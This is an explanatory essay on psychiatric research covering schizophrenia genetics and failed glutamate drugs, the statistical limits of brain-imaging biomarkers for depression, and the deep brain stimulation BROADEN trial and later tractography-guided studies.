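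*Schizophrenia risk from complex variation of complement component 4* (Sekar, Bialas and colleagues, 2016) traced part of the genetic risk for schizophrenia to the C4 genes. C4 proteins help mark microbes and debris so that immune cells remove them. The genes come in two versions, *C4A* and *C4B*, and people have different numbers of copies of each. Using postmortem brain tissue, the researchers worked out how each common arrangement of copies affected the genes' activity. They then inferred which arrangements tens of thousands of patients and controls had. The more *C4A* activity an arrangement produced, the higher the risk of schizophrenia. Mice without C4 removed fewer synapses while their visual system was developing.

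This suggested an appealing explanation. The brain normally prunes many of its synapses during adolescence, shortly before schizophrenia tends to appear, and too much C4A might cause it to prune too many. However, C4A's effect on risk is small. The riskiest common arrangement of the C4 genes has an odds ratio of about 1.3 compared with the safest, which would raise a 1% risk to about 1.3%. Most of the direct evidence on pruning comes from animals and cells, and *Molecular Signatures of Schizophrenia and Insights into Potential Biological Convergence* (2025) still says only that C4A "may contribute" to altered pruning.

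Ten years on, the C4 finding has not led to a treatment. A drug that blocked C4 would have to enter the brain, and doctors would probably have to give it to teenagers for years before any symptoms appeared. Risk scores cannot identify which teenagers will become ill, so most of those treated would never have developed schizophrenia, and the drug might weaken their defences against infection. The closest clinical evidence concerns minocycline, an antibiotic that dampens microglia, the immune cells that remove synapses. Deakin, Suckling and colleagues (2018), in *The benefit of minocycline on negative symptoms of schizophrenia in patients with recent-onset psychosis*, gave it or placebo to 207 patients for a year and found no benefit. But minocycline does not specifically block C4, and the patients were already ill, so the trial is weak evidence about whether blocking C4 earlier would help.

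### Rare variants in ten genes

Rare variants that disable a gene avoid some of these difficulties. A variant that cuts a protein short usually means that the cell makes less of it, so both the gene involved and the direction of the effect are clear. Such variants tend to stay rare because people with severe schizophrenia have fewer children on average.

In *Rare coding variants in 10 genes confer substantial risk for schizophrenia*, Singh, Poterba and colleagues (2022) compared the protein-coding DNA of 24,248 patients with that of 97,322 controls. Each variant was too rare to test on its own, so they counted the damaging variants in each gene together. They also looked in 3,402 patients for mutations that neither parent carried. Ten genes passed a strict significance threshold, with odds ratios between 3 and 50.

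One of the ten was *GRIN2A*, which encodes part of the NMDA receptor, one of the brain's main receptors for glutamate. Twelve patients and two controls had the most damaging kinds of variant, which gives an odds ratio of about 24. If the baseline risk is 1%, such a variant would raise it to about 20%. With so few carriers, the true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 221. A common variant near the same gene also raises risk, with an odds ratio of only 1.057. Singh and colleagues regard this as a natural dose-response curve, in which greater disturbance of the gene has a greater effect.

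These findings are limited by how rare the variants are. Singh and colleagues estimate that 0.86% of patients carry a damaging variant in any of the ten genes. Most of the ten also have very general functions in the cell. The Broad Institute's *Two large studies reveal genes and genome regions that influence schizophrenia risk* mentions *SETD1A*, which helps control the activity of other genes, and *CUL1*, which helps cells recycle proteins. Restoring a missing protein is usually harder than blocking an overactive one, and altering such basic processes throughout the body is risky.

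In a larger study, the September preprint *Analysis of Rare Coding Variation Identifies New Genetic Contributors to Schizophrenia*, Sealock, Dowd and colleagues (2026) analysed 87,959 patients and 150,587 controls and found 16 genes at the strict threshold. These include six of the original ten, among them *SETD1A*, but not the two glutamate receptor genes, *GRIN2A* and *GRIA3*. Those two may be among 24 further genes that passed a looser threshold, and *GRIN2A* has separate support from common variants. Still, the rare-variant evidence for glutamate looks less secure than it did in 2022.

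### The glutamate hypothesis

The idea that glutamate matters in schizophrenia is much older than this genetic evidence and came from the effects of phencyclidine (PCP). In the 1950s, doctors tried PCP as an anaesthetic and found that some patients woke up with hallucinations, paranoia and disordered thinking, while others became withdrawn and emotionally flat. These effects resembled schizophrenia more closely than those of amphetamine, which raises dopamine and mainly produces hallucinations and delusions. In the 1980s, pharmacologists showed that PCP, like ketamine, blocks the NMDA receptor, a type of glutamate receptor. This suggested that these receptors may be underactive in schizophrenia.

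Pharmacologists had again inferred a theory from a drug's effects. This time the drug was PCP, which causes symptoms instead of relieving them, so the theory needed other evidence. The 2022 findings mattered because they did not depend on PCP. According to the Broad Institute, they were the first solid genetic evidence for the theory.

Companies had started looking for drugs long before. Activating NMDA receptors directly is dangerous, since too much glutamate signalling can cause seizures and kill neurons. But the receptors open only if glycine or D-serine binds to them along with glutamate. A protein called glycine transporter 1 (GlyT1) removes glycine from around the synapse. A drug that blocks GlyT1 should leave more glycine there and strengthen the receptors' response to glutamate.

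Roche's bitopertin was the first such drug to reach large trials, mainly as a treatment for negative symptoms. *Effect of Bitopertin, a Glycine Reuptake Inhibitor, on Negative Symptoms of Schizophrenia* (Umbricht, Alberati and colleagues, 2014) reported an eight-week phase 2 trial in 323 patients. Among those who followed the protocol, negative symptoms fell by about 25% on the two lower doses and by 19% on placebo, while the highest dose did no better than placebo. Roche's phase 3 trials did not confirm the benefit, and the company stopped developing bitopertin for schizophrenia.

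Boehringer Ingelheim tried the same mechanism for a different problem, the trouble with memory, attention and planning that many people with schizophrenia have. No approved drug treats this. In a phase 2 trial, the company's GlyT1 blocker, iclepertin, improved scores on cognitive tests by about two points more than placebo. The company then ran three identical phase 3 trials, called CONNEX, at 338 centres in 41 countries. In these trials, 1,835 patients took iclepertin or placebo once a day for 26 weeks, in addition to their usual antipsychotic. Keefe, Harvey and colleagues published the results in December 2025, in *Efficacy and safety of iclepertin for cognitive impairment associated with schizophrenia*.

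The primary endpoint was the change in a combined score from a standard set of cognitive tests. Psychiatric Times' *Iclepertin Found Ineffective in Treating Cognitive Impairment Associated With Schizophrenia* (2025) gives the average improvement as 2.293 points on iclepertin and 2.166 on placebo. Both groups probably improved in part because they had practised the tests. The difference was 0.127 points (95% confidence interval −0.396 to 0.650). One standard deviation in the general population is 10 points, so even the top of the interval would be a benefit of only 0.065 standard deviations, too small for a patient to notice. Patients on iclepertin also did no better on measures of everyday functioning.

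This failure was much more informative than most. The trials were large enough to rule out a useful average effect, and the drug very probably reached its target, since the company had already shown that iclepertin raised glycine levels in the spinal fluid of healthy volunteers. But the extra glycine may not have made NMDA receptors noticeably more active in patients, because the receptors may already have been nearly saturated. The investigators concluded only that raising glycine or D-serine may not be enough in "the broad population of patients with schizophrenia."

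Given that qualification, the hypothesis could still be right if the drug helps only people whose NMDA receptors are deficient. In the data from Singh and colleagues, about one patient in 2,000 had a severely damaging *GRIN2A* variant. At that rate, CONNEX would have included about one such person, too few to test this idea. Or the drug may have been given too late, since *GRIN2A* becomes much more active in the brain during childhood and adolescence, and the average CONNEX patient was almost 35.

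Both suggestions are reasonable, but no trial evidence supports either. Paul and Potter had already observed in 2023 that drugs meant to enhance NMDA receptors had done little for any core symptom of schizophrenia. Together with the CONNEX results, this makes the case for giving such drugs to unselected adults very weak. But the idea behind CONNEX came from PCP, and the trial enrolled its first patient in September 2021, before either of the 2022 papers appeared, so iclepertin should not be counted as a failure of genetics.

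### Does genetic support predict success?

Good evidence suggests that human genetics can help drug discovery. *Refining the impact of genetic support on drug development success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) compared drug programmes across medicine according to whether human genetics linked the drug's target to the disease. Programmes with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from clinical trials to approval. If 8 in 100 unsupported programmes succeeded, about 21 in 100 supported ones would. Most supported programmes would still fail, but a company that could choose its targets this way would save a great deal of money.

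The same analysis found that the size of the genetic effect made little difference. This answers a common objection to GWAS, that a variant with an odds ratio of 1.06 cannot point to anything important. A drug can change a protein's activity a lot even if the variant changes it only slightly. For example, one of the 108 schizophrenia loci found in 2014 contains the gene for the D2 dopamine receptor, which antipsychotics block. The variant there has a tiny effect on risk, but these drugs are the main treatment for psychosis. If chlorpromazine had never existed, a GWAS might have led researchers to the receptor.

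But confidence about which gene was responsible did make a difference, and this is where schizophrenia genetics is weakest. Psychiatry also lacks other things that have helped elsewhere. People born with broken copies of *PCSK9* have low cholesterol and few heart attacks, which gave companies a reason to block the protein. A blood test then showed within weeks whether a drug was working, but no blood test tracks schizophrenia. The figure of 2.6 is an average over all of medicine, and too few genetically guided psychiatric drugs exist to tell whether it applies to them.

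Researchers are still mostly choosing targets. *Identifying drug targets for schizophrenia through gene prioritization* (2026) lists 101 genes that probably contribute to the disorder. Seven of them appear to be feasible drug targets but have no existing drug, including *GRM1*, which encodes another glutamate receptor. The paper also proposes studying genes that schizophrenia shares with addiction, because addiction can be modeled better in rodents than schizophrenia can. Drug development takes so long that it is too early to say the genetic findings of 2022 have failed.

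Vafidemstat, from the Spanish company Oryzon, is perhaps the drug in human trials most closely connected to a schizophrenia gene. It blocks LSD1, an enzyme that removes some of the chemical marks that the *SETD1A* protein adds to the packaging of DNA. *Recapitulation and Reversal of Schizophrenia-Related Phenotypes in Setd1a-Deficient Mice* (Mukai, Cannavò and colleagues, 2019) found that blocking LSD1 restored working memory in mice with only one functioning copy of the gene. Switching the gene back on in adult mice also helped, which suggests that treatment may still work after adolescence. Oryzon has taken vafidemstat into a phase 2 trial in schizophrenia. The company was already developing the drug for other conditions, so genetics gave it a reason to test the drug in schizophrenia but did not lead to the drug's discovery.

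## Brain imaging and the search for diagnostic tests

A scanner can examine the brain while someone is ill, whereas a person's DNA is the same before and after schizophrenia appears. Psychiatrists hoped that imaging would give them a test to identify a disorder in an individual patient or show which treatment would help. Nakano, Takamura and colleagues (2022) point out in *The development of biomarkers in psychiatry* that psychiatrists still diagnose mainly by interviewing and observing people, which makes it hard to choose the right treatment at the first visit. Two patients diagnosed with depression may also have quite different underlying problems. Kelly and colleagues describe the hope that biomarkers would sort such patients into subgroups, much as oncologists now choose drugs according to a cancer's genetic signature.

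As of 2026, doctors do not routinely use brain imaging to diagnose depression, schizophrenia or any other common psychiatric disorder. They do sometimes scan patients with psychosis, but to check for a tumour or another neurological cause.

### What the scanners measure

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) uses a strong magnetic field and radio waves to make pictures of the brain. Structural MRI shows anatomy, such as the thickness of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. *Functional MRI* (fMRI) tracks activity indirectly. When neurons in a region become more active, blood vessels supply more oxygen than the neurons use, and the scanner detects the change because blood's magnetic properties depend on how much oxygen it carries. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the translational gap in systems neuroscience*, note that this signal combines seconds of activity from millions of neurons.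 Neurons communicate within milliseconds, and neighbouring ones can have different functions, so fMRI misses much of the detail that researchers can record in animals.

In a task study, people do something in the scanner, such as matching pictures of frightened or angry faces, and researchers subtract the activity measured during a more neutral task, such as matching shapes. In a resting-state study, people lie still, and researchers calculate how closely activity in each pair of regions rises and falls together, which they call *functional connectivity*. A brain map with 394 regions has 77,421 pairs, so chance findings are a serious risk, as they are in genetics.

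### Promising results from a few dozen people

Early studies trained a *classifier*, a program that learns to tell patients' scans from those of healthy people. *Structural neuroimaging as clinical predictor* (2018) reviews several of these studies. One classifier separated 20 patients with treatment-resistant depression from 21 healthy people with 85% accuracy. Another reached 83% with 29 patients and 30 healthy people, but the researchers had chosen its brain measures using the whole sample, including the people it was tested on. Because of this error, known as *leakage*, its accuracy on new patients would probably have been lower.

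Small tests are unreliable even without leakage. *Systematic Misestimation of Machine Learning Performance in Neuroimaging Studies of Depression* (2019) reports that measured accuracy averaged about 66%, but ranged from 35% to 90% in tests of 20 people and from 57% to 74% in tests of 150. A team that happened to get 90% with 20 people would have had an exciting paper, while a team that got 35% would probably have assumed that something had gone wrong.

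### How small the associations are

The same problem affects studies that do not try to diagnose anyone. A *brain-wide association study* measures correlations across many people between features of the brain and a trait, such as intelligence or the severity of psychiatric symptoms. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022) used three datasets with about 50,000 participants in total to estimate the size of these correlations. Their main analysis covered 3,928 American children aged 9 and 10 who had kept still enough in the scanner.

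A correlation, written *r*, is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 or −1 when one perfectly predicts the other. Its square is the share of variation they have in common. The median correlation in the children, ignoring sign, was 0.01. Only the top 1% exceeded 0.06, which corresponds to less than 0.4% of the variation. The largest correlation that replicated in a second group of children was 0.16.

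Detecting such weak links takes a lot of people. For a 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of success, the required sample is about

$$n \approx \left(\frac{2.8}{\operatorname{atanh} r}\right)^2 + 3.$$

The function atanh barely changes a small correlation, but it makes the standard error about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ whatever the true value of *r*. A result is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of studies to reach significance, the true value has to be 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, or 2.8 from zero.

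A study needs about 194 people to detect a correlation of 0.2, 782 for 0.1 and 2,176 for 0.06. Marek and colleagues estimate 2,200 for 0.06, or 9,500 after correcting for the many brain features tested. They put the median imaging study at about 25 people, and scanning costs roughly $1,000 an hour.

In a study of 25 people, the typical chance error is about 0.21, so a correlation has to reach roughly 0.40 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.06, only about 6% of studies will find a significant one, barely more than the 5% that would if there were no link. All of those studies will report a correlation more than six times too large, and about one in five will report it in the wrong direction. If journals mainly publish significant results, people will mostly read these studies.

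Correcting for multiple tests, which is normally good practice, worsens the inflation of effect sizes in a small sample because only the most extreme flukes remain significant. Marek and colleagues found that with fewer than 500 people, a significant association had about a 5% chance of being significant again in a second sample of the same size. With nearly 2,000 people, the chance was still only 25%. Candidate-gene studies of schizophrenia had failed for much the same reason. Marek and colleagues recommend pooling far more data, as geneticists did.

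Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) replied in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes* that researchers need fewer people if they combine many brain features in one model. Marek and colleagues' own data partly support this. In the best case, a combined model predicted one measure of cognitive ability in new children with a correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.16 for the best single feature. On average, though, the combined models' correlations fell from 0.46 in the children used to build them to 0.17 in new ones, and they predicted psychiatric symptoms less well than cognitive ability.

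### Group averages and individual patients

Most of the children in that analysis were not psychiatric patients, so the differences might be larger in people who are clearly ill. In *Quantifying Deviations of Brain Structure and Function in Major Depressive Disorder*, Winter, Leenings and colleagues (2022) tested this with 861 people with current or past depression and 948 healthy people. The two German sites used the same diagnostic interviews and closely matched scanner settings. For each type of scan, the researchers picked the brain measure that differed most between the groups, so their results are closer to an upper limit than a typical difference.

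Even on these measures, the distributions for patients and healthy people overlapped by 87 to 95%. Guessing from a single measure whether someone was depressed was right 54 to 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The results were almost the same when the researchers limited the patient group to people with acute or chronic depression.

A difference can be certain at the level of groups and still be useless for diagnosis. If the scores in two equally large groups follow bell curves of the same width, the best possible accuracy is 1 minus half the overlap. For an overlap of 87%, that is

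$$1-\frac{0.87}{2}=0.565.$$

With that much overlap, the two averages are about 0.33 standard deviations apart. In a study of this size, that gap is about seven times the typical chance fluctuation, so it is real beyond reasonable doubt. But a doctor could learn almost nothing from a patient's score about whether that patient was depressed. For a test to be right 90% of the time, the averages would have to be about 2.6 standard deviations apart.

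One of the best-established findings in depression is that the hippocampus, a region important for memory, is slightly smaller on average in patients. Schmaal, Veltman and colleagues (2015) reported this in *Subcortical brain alterations in major depressive disorder*, which compared 1,728 patients with 7,199 healthy people. According to *More Alike Than Different* (Winter, Leenings and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of a German study, a classifier based on this difference would be right 52.6% of the time. The preprint also cites a meta-analysis of 99 fMRI studies of depression that found no brain location where their results converged. *Multimodal Abnormalities of Brain Structure and Function in Major Depressive Disorder* (2020) reports that the abnormalities on which earlier meta-analyses did find agreement also occurred in other disorders, so they could not have distinguished depression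 from those disorders.

Winter, Blanke and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Biomarkers for Major Depressive Disorder*, looked for a pattern across many measures, since depression might not show up in any single one. They trained 2.4 million models on 1,801 people from the same project, testing each model on people it had not learned from. The best accuracy was 62%, and combining all the types of scan did not improve it. A questionnaire about childhood maltreatment reached 70.5%, and one about social support reached 70.6%. Neither questionnaire is thereby a diagnostic test, because depression can change how people remember their childhood and can drive their friends away.

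Suppose a clinic gave a test with 62% accuracy to 1,000 people, of whom 100 were depressed. The test would flag 62 of the 100, but it would also flag 342 of the other 900. Only about 15% of the people with a positive result would be depressed.

Even 62% can be too optimistic when the data come from many hospitals. *Multi-site benchmark classification of major depressive disorder* (2024) reports that accuracy fell from about 62% to about 52% after the scans were adjusted for differences between sites. If one hospital contributes mostly patients and another mostly healthy volunteers, a classifier can score well by recognising the scanner. That probably explains the drop, although such adjustment can also remove some real differences between the groups.

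### Would better measurements help?

Defenders of imaging argue that noisy measurements hide real links. *Test-retest reliability* is roughly the share of variation in a measurement that reflects stable differences between people rather than changes from one scan to the next. In 2020, Maxwell Elliott and colleagues pooled 90 experiments and found that reliability averaged only about 0.4 for common fMRI tasks. One reason is that researchers often chose tasks because they produced the same response in nearly everyone. For example, looking at frightened faces activates the amygdala, a region involved in fear, in most people, which makes the task useful for mapping the brain but poor for telling people apart.

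Noise shrinks a correlation by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together. If the true correlation between a brain measure and a questionnaire is 0.1, and their reliabilities are 0.4 and 0.94, researchers will on average observe

$$0.1\times\sqrt{0.4\times0.94}\approx0.061.$$

The required sample then rises from 782 people to about 2,100, so better tasks could make studies much cheaper.

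But noise explains only part of the problem. In one dataset that Marek and colleagues used, with six minutes of scanning per person, functional connectivity had a reliability of 0.39 and a median correlation of 0.02 with a measure of intelligence. In another, with an hour of scanning per person, the reliability rose to 0.79, but the median correlation was still only 0.03. Cortical thickness has near-perfect reliability, above 0.96, and its correlations with symptoms are also tiny.

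Winter and colleagues made a similar calculation for their classifiers. If the scans had a reliability of 0.5, removing all the noise would raise the accuracy of their best functional connectivity model from 61.5% to 66.3%. They also corrected for errors in the diagnoses, since psychiatrists often disagree about who has depression. With a very pessimistic published figure for this disagreement, the estimated accuracy rose to about 72%. The study had used structured interviews, which should produce more consistent diagnoses than that figure assumes, so 72% is probably too high.

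The remaining possibility is that "depression" covers several conditions with different effects on the brain, and that these effects cancel out when researchers average over everyone with the diagnosis. Patients with severe symptoms were somewhat easier to classify, which is weak evidence for this, but models trained only on acutely or repeatedly ill patients did no better. However, those models had fewer people to learn from. Researchers now have larger samples for studying such differences, including the 5,146 people in *Decomposing neuroanatomical heterogeneity in depression* (Sempach, Ulrich and colleagues, 2026).

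### Predicting who will respond to treatment

A scan that can't diagnose a disorder could still be useful if it helped a doctor choose a treatment. Many patients try several antidepressants before one works, and each attempt takes weeks. Researchers have looked for predictors of treatment response in MRI and in electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. EEG tracks activity millisecond by millisecond and is much cheaper than MRI, but it locates the activity poorly.

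A useful marker has to predict who will do better on one treatment than on another, or than on placebo, and not just who will improve. Patients with mild symptoms, for example, may tend to recover whatever they take, so a marker of mildness would predict recovery without helping anyone choose a drug. In 2020, Wei Wu, Amit Etkin and colleagues reported an EEG pattern that seemed to meet this requirement. In data from 309 patients in a placebo-controlled trial, it predicted improvement on the SSRI sertraline but not on placebo.

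That is stronger evidence than a classifier that separates patients from healthy people, but the researchers found the pattern by analysing a trial after it had finished. A more demanding test would be a prospective trial, in which researchers fix the marker in advance, randomly assign patients to marker-guided treatment or usual care, and compare how many recover. A marker could pass every earlier test and still fail this one, for instance if doctors already make most of the same choices without it.

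In *Machine learning approaches in the therapeutic outcome prediction in major depressive disorder*, Ntam, Huebner and colleagues (2025) reviewed attempts from 2016 to 2024 to predict depression treatment outcomes from many kinds of patient data, and asked whether European clinics could use these methods. They state that nobody has yet sufficiently shown that such systems can be applied in clinical settings.

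### Repeated scans and drug testing

Small imaging studies can still be good science. Marek and colleagues note that averaging scans from about 25 people is enough to map the typical organisation of the human brain, and that scanning one person many times gives a precise map of that person's brain. They recommend following the same people over time, ideally before and after a treatment. In *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024) also argue that researchers can improve replication through study design, not only by recruiting more participants.

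A hypothetical example shows why repeated scans help. Suppose a drug lowers activity in some region by 3 units, and people differ from one another with a standard deviation of 10. A study comparing a drug group with a placebo group would need about 175 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If researchers instead scanned each person once on the drug and once on placebo, and the two scans had a correlation of 0.8, about 35 people would be enough, because comparing each person's two scans removes most of the differences between people.

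This makes imaging better suited to checking target engagement than to diagnosis. The researcher already knows who took the drug and only needs to find out whether it changed the brain. Even so, Paul and Potter wrote in 2023 that PET and fMRI had "yet to prove instrumental in finding new drugs" for psychiatry, and Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about fMRI's record in finding treatment targets.

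Imaging has been much more useful in Alzheimer's disease. Pathologists had already found plaques of a protein called amyloid in patients' brains after death, so chemists could design PET tracers that bind to the plaques. According to Paul and Potter, these scans and other biomarkers let researchers detect the disease before symptoms appear and follow its progress, which helped companies develop the first drugs that slow it. Nobody has found a comparable abnormality in depression or schizophrenia for a tracer to detect. Psychiatric researchers have still used fMRI to test whether a kappa-opioid blocker affected the brain's response to reward, and they have used scans to decide where to stimulate the brains of people with depression.

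## Depression circuits and brain stimulation

Brain scans can show that a region is unusually active in people with depression, but not whether the activity causes the illness or results from it. To find out, researchers have to change the activity and see what happens. They can do this very precisely in mice, but in patients they have to use electrodes or magnetic coils, which are much cruder. The best-known attempt to treat depression this way did no better than a sham treatment in its main trial.

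### Controlling circuits in animals

*Optogenetics* uses light to control neurons. Researchers put a gene from algae, which codes for a light-sensitive protein, into a harmless virus and inject the virus into an animal's brain. A genetic switch ensures that only one type of neuron makes the protein. When they shine light on these neurons through an implanted optical fibre, the protein lets charged particles in and the neurons fire within milliseconds. Other light-sensitive proteins silence neurons.

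*Chemogenetics* uses a drug in place of light. Here the virus carries the gene for an altered receptor, which responds to a compound with few other effects but not to the brain's own messengers. Injecting the compound switches the chosen neurons on or off for hours. The animal doesn't need a fibre in its brain, but researchers can't control the timing as precisely.

Weeks of stress can make mice avoid other mice. If activating a group of neurons makes unstressed mice do the same, and silencing those neurons makes stressed mice sociable again, then the neurons help cause the avoidance. Scanning patients cannot establish that kind of causal link. But the finding only concerns avoidance in mice, and Wang and colleagues point out that animal tests cannot reproduce the guilt and hopelessness of human depression. They add that different circuit faults can produce the same behaviour, and that other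 pathways often compensate when researchers silence one. An effect that is obvious in a short experiment might therefore fade over months of treatment.

Wang and colleagues count more than 14,000 publications on optogenetics since about 2005 and two to five optogenetic treatments in early human testing. For chemogenetics, they count more than 3,900 publications, no approved treatments and no active clinical trials. The publication counts are a poor measure of psychiatric research, because a database search for a technique also finds reviews and studies of other organs. The treatment count also overstates progress in psychiatry. Their example of an optogenetic treatment is gene therapy for the retina, which makes surviving cells in a damaged eye sensitive to light. The eye is unusually easy to treat this way because surgeons can inject it directly and light reaches it without an implant. Neither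 technique has produced a psychiatric treatment, so the gap in psychiatry is even wider than their table suggests.

To treat depression with optogenetics, doctors would have to alter a patient's neurons permanently with a virus and implant a light source in the brain. A human brain is roughly 3,000 times as heavy as a mouse's, so the virus would have to spread through far more tissue. Few patients or regulators would accept the procedure without good evidence about which neurons to target, and that evidence currently comes mostly from mice.

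Doctors therefore use other tools. *Deep brain stimulation* (DBS) sends electrical pulses through implanted electrodes and affects every type of cell within a few millimetres. *Transcranial magnetic stimulation* (TMS) works from outside the skull and affects an area of cortex centimetres wide. Neither tool can repeat the experiment that identified the circuit. For example, Wang and colleagues report that silencing certain dopamine neurons in rodents strongly suppresses reward-seeking, while DBS targeting the same circuit in people with addiction has had inconsistent results and significant side effects.

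### Area 25 and the first patients

Surgeons had used deep brain stimulation (DBS) for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease for more than a decade before anyone tried it on area 25, a small region deep in the front of the brain. Area 25 is part of the subcallosal cingulate, which surgeons had sometimes deliberately damaged to treat severe depression. The neurologist Helen Mayberg chose it mainly because of brain imaging. According to *Opportunities and challenges for the use of deep brain stimulation*, the region became more active when healthy people felt sad and was overactive in people with depression. After antidepressant treatment, its activity fell in patients who improved but did not change in those who didn't. Some of this evidence came from repeated scans of the same people rather than comparisons between patients and healthy people.

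Mayberg believed that area 25 was a junction in a network that regulates mood, and that electrical stimulation might calm it. Between 2003 and 2006 she and her colleagues tested this on 20 people, first in Toronto and then in Atlanta. A surgeon placed an electrode in each side of the brain and connected both to a battery in the chest. Mayberg published the first six cases in 2005, and four of those patients had lasting improvement. The Wire Science's *A Scrapped Clinical Trial Shows How a Drug Might Work* quotes Insel calling the work "a new way of understanding depression".

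A later group of 17 patients at Emory University in Atlanta also did well. After six months, 41% had responded to treatment. After two years, 11 of 12 patients (92%) had responded, though the other five had no two-year results. Still, these patients had been severely depressed for years and had tried many treatments, so few would have been likely to recover without help.

The studies were *open-label*, so everyone knew the patients were receiving real stimulation. The patients had also had brain surgery and close attention from an enthusiastic team, either of which could have made them feel better. Mayberg also had a financial interest, since she part-owned a patent on the procedure and received fees from St Jude Medical, which made the device.

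### The BROADEN trial

St Jude then paid for a randomised trial called BROADEN, with a planned enrolment of 201 people. *Subcallosal cingulate deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* (2017) reports the results for the 90 who received implants between 2008 and 2012. All had tried at least four treatments without improving. Two weeks after surgery, a computer assigned 60 to active stimulation and 30 to sham stimulation, in which the device stayed off. Neither the patients nor the people rating their symptoms knew who was in which group.

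The primary endpoint was a fall of at least 40% in a patient's depression score, averaged over months four to six, without any worsening in everyday functioning. Twelve patients on active stimulation (20%) met it, compared with five on sham (17%). The difference was about 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −13 to +20. The designers had hoped for 40% against 18.5%, a difference of 21.5 points. BROADEN makes a benefit of that size unlikely, but the trial was too small to rule out a more modest one.

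Twenty-eight patients had serious adverse events, and the investigators attributed at least one event in seven of them to the device or the surgery. The Wire Science reported that two patients died by suicide over the whole study. Suicide is common in people this ill, so these deaths do not show that stimulation caused them.

### The futility analysis

BROADEN stopped early after a *futility analysis*, an estimate made partway through a trial of its chance of success if it continues. The statisticians simulated the rest of the trial 5,000 times. They assumed response rates halfway between those the designers had hoped for and those seen so far, which works out to about 30% on active stimulation and 19% on sham. They then added each set of simulated patients to the real ones and counted how often the combined results reached statistical significance.

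Under the rules agreed with the FDA, BROADEN had to stop if its chance of success was below 10%. The Wire Science reports that the calculated chance was about one in six, so BROADEN passed. St Jude stopped it anyway and never publicly gave a reason. An industry newsletter then reported that the trial had "failed a futility analysis", and many people concluded that the FDA had ended it.

But one in six was a generous estimate, because it assumed that later patients would do considerably better than earlier ones. If they had responded at the rates already observed, the chance of success would have been about 2%. Implanting and treating each patient could cost more than $100,000, so St Jude had a commercial reason to stop, even though the rules allowed it to continue.

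### Improvement after two years

St Jude kept paying for follow-up, and patients continued to improve. After two years, about half of those in the original active group had responded. MDedge's *Rethinking deep brain stimulation for depression* (2017) gives 48%, and The Wire Science gives 50%. *Revisiting Deep Brain Stimulation for Depression* (de Quevedo, 2025) reports that a 2025 pooled analysis of 172 patients from five studies found a similar two-year response rate of 55%.

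Nobody can say how much of this improvement came from the stimulation. Every device was switched on after six months, so there was no longer a sham group. Patients could also change their medication and psychotherapy during this period, and depression fluctuates even when treatment doesn't change. Response rates depend on how researchers count patients who drop out, and 37 of the 90 patients eventually had their devices removed, most because they felt no benefit.

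The patients who started on sham stimulation did not improve significantly in the six months after their devices were turned on. If stimulation worked within six months, they should have improved clearly. The treatment may be ineffective, or it may take longer than six months to work.

Individual cases can look more persuasive. The Wire Science describes Lisa Wick, a teacher who recovered after receiving an implant in 2008 and stayed well until about 2015, when an infection forced surgeons to remove it and her depression returned. Nearly a year later, surgeons implanted a new device in the same position with the same settings, and she recovered again over the following year. This sequence is stronger evidence than a single recovery, but Wick knew when she had a device, so her expectations could have contributed to both the relapse and the second recovery.

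### Why the trial might have failed

A strong placebo effect doesn't explain BROADEN's failure very well, although it is a common explanation for failed depression trials and *Closing the Loop on Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression* lists "multiple strong placebos" among the lessons of DBS research. The designers expected 18.5% of patients on sham stimulation to respond, and 17% did, but the response rate to active stimulation was only half what they expected. Placebo effects may help explain why the earlier, open-label results looked so good, particularly since BROADEN's patients knew they had a one in three chance of starting with an inactive device.

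Six months may also have been too short. The investigators chose that limit partly because they thought it unethical to leave very ill people on sham stimulation for longer. A slow effect would explain why patients kept improving, but not why the Emory patients had responded at twice BROADEN's rate by six months. Something else must have differed between the studies, even if only chance or expectation.

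BROADEN's patients had lived with treatment-resistant depression for an average of 12 years, compared with five in Mayberg's earlier studies. Mayberg had also begun to select people with what she calls a "classically melancholic" depression, while BROADEN neither sought nor excluded them. People with this type of depression think and move slowly, their mood changes little in response to events, and they feel active mental pain rather than just a lack of pleasure.

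The electrodes may have been in the wrong place too. Experts chose each patient's target from the anatomy visible on an ordinary MRI scan. As BROADEN began, Mayberg was switching to *tractography*, which uses the movement of water in the brain to trace *white matter*, the bundles of fibres that connect regions. An electrode in the correct region can still miss a bundle a few millimetres away. BROADEN's rules also made a poor choice hard to correct. Staff could increase the current in fixed steps and then add a second electrode contact, but could not change the settings after ten weeks.

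So Mayberg's map could be right even though BROADEN failed. A surgeon who knows that area 25 is involved in depression still doesn't know which fibres to stimulate, how strongly or for how long, or which patients need it. Researchers had to work these things out in patients, and St Jude began a large trial before they had done so. But these choices also make the theory hard to refute, because its defenders can blame almost any negative trial on one of them. The defenders therefore need to test each choice separately.

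### Tractography and recorded brain signals

Researchers have studied the placement explanation most closely. They first looked back at 16 patients and traced which fibres each person's electrodes had activated. NEJM Journal Watch reports that six patients had responded after six months and 12 after two years, and that stimulation had activated the same three pathways on both sides of the brain in all the responders. Only four patients had not responded by two years, so with such a small comparison group the pattern could easily have arisen by chance.

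Riva-Posse, Choi and colleagues then used tractography to choose the target before surgery in a pilot study. Alagapan, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Cingulate dynamics track depression recovery with deep brain stimulation*, treated another ten patients this way, placing the electrodes where four bundles meet. After 24 weeks, the depression scores of nine of the ten had fallen by more than half, and seven were in remission. BROADEN's response rate was only 20%, even with an easier definition of response, and a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance.

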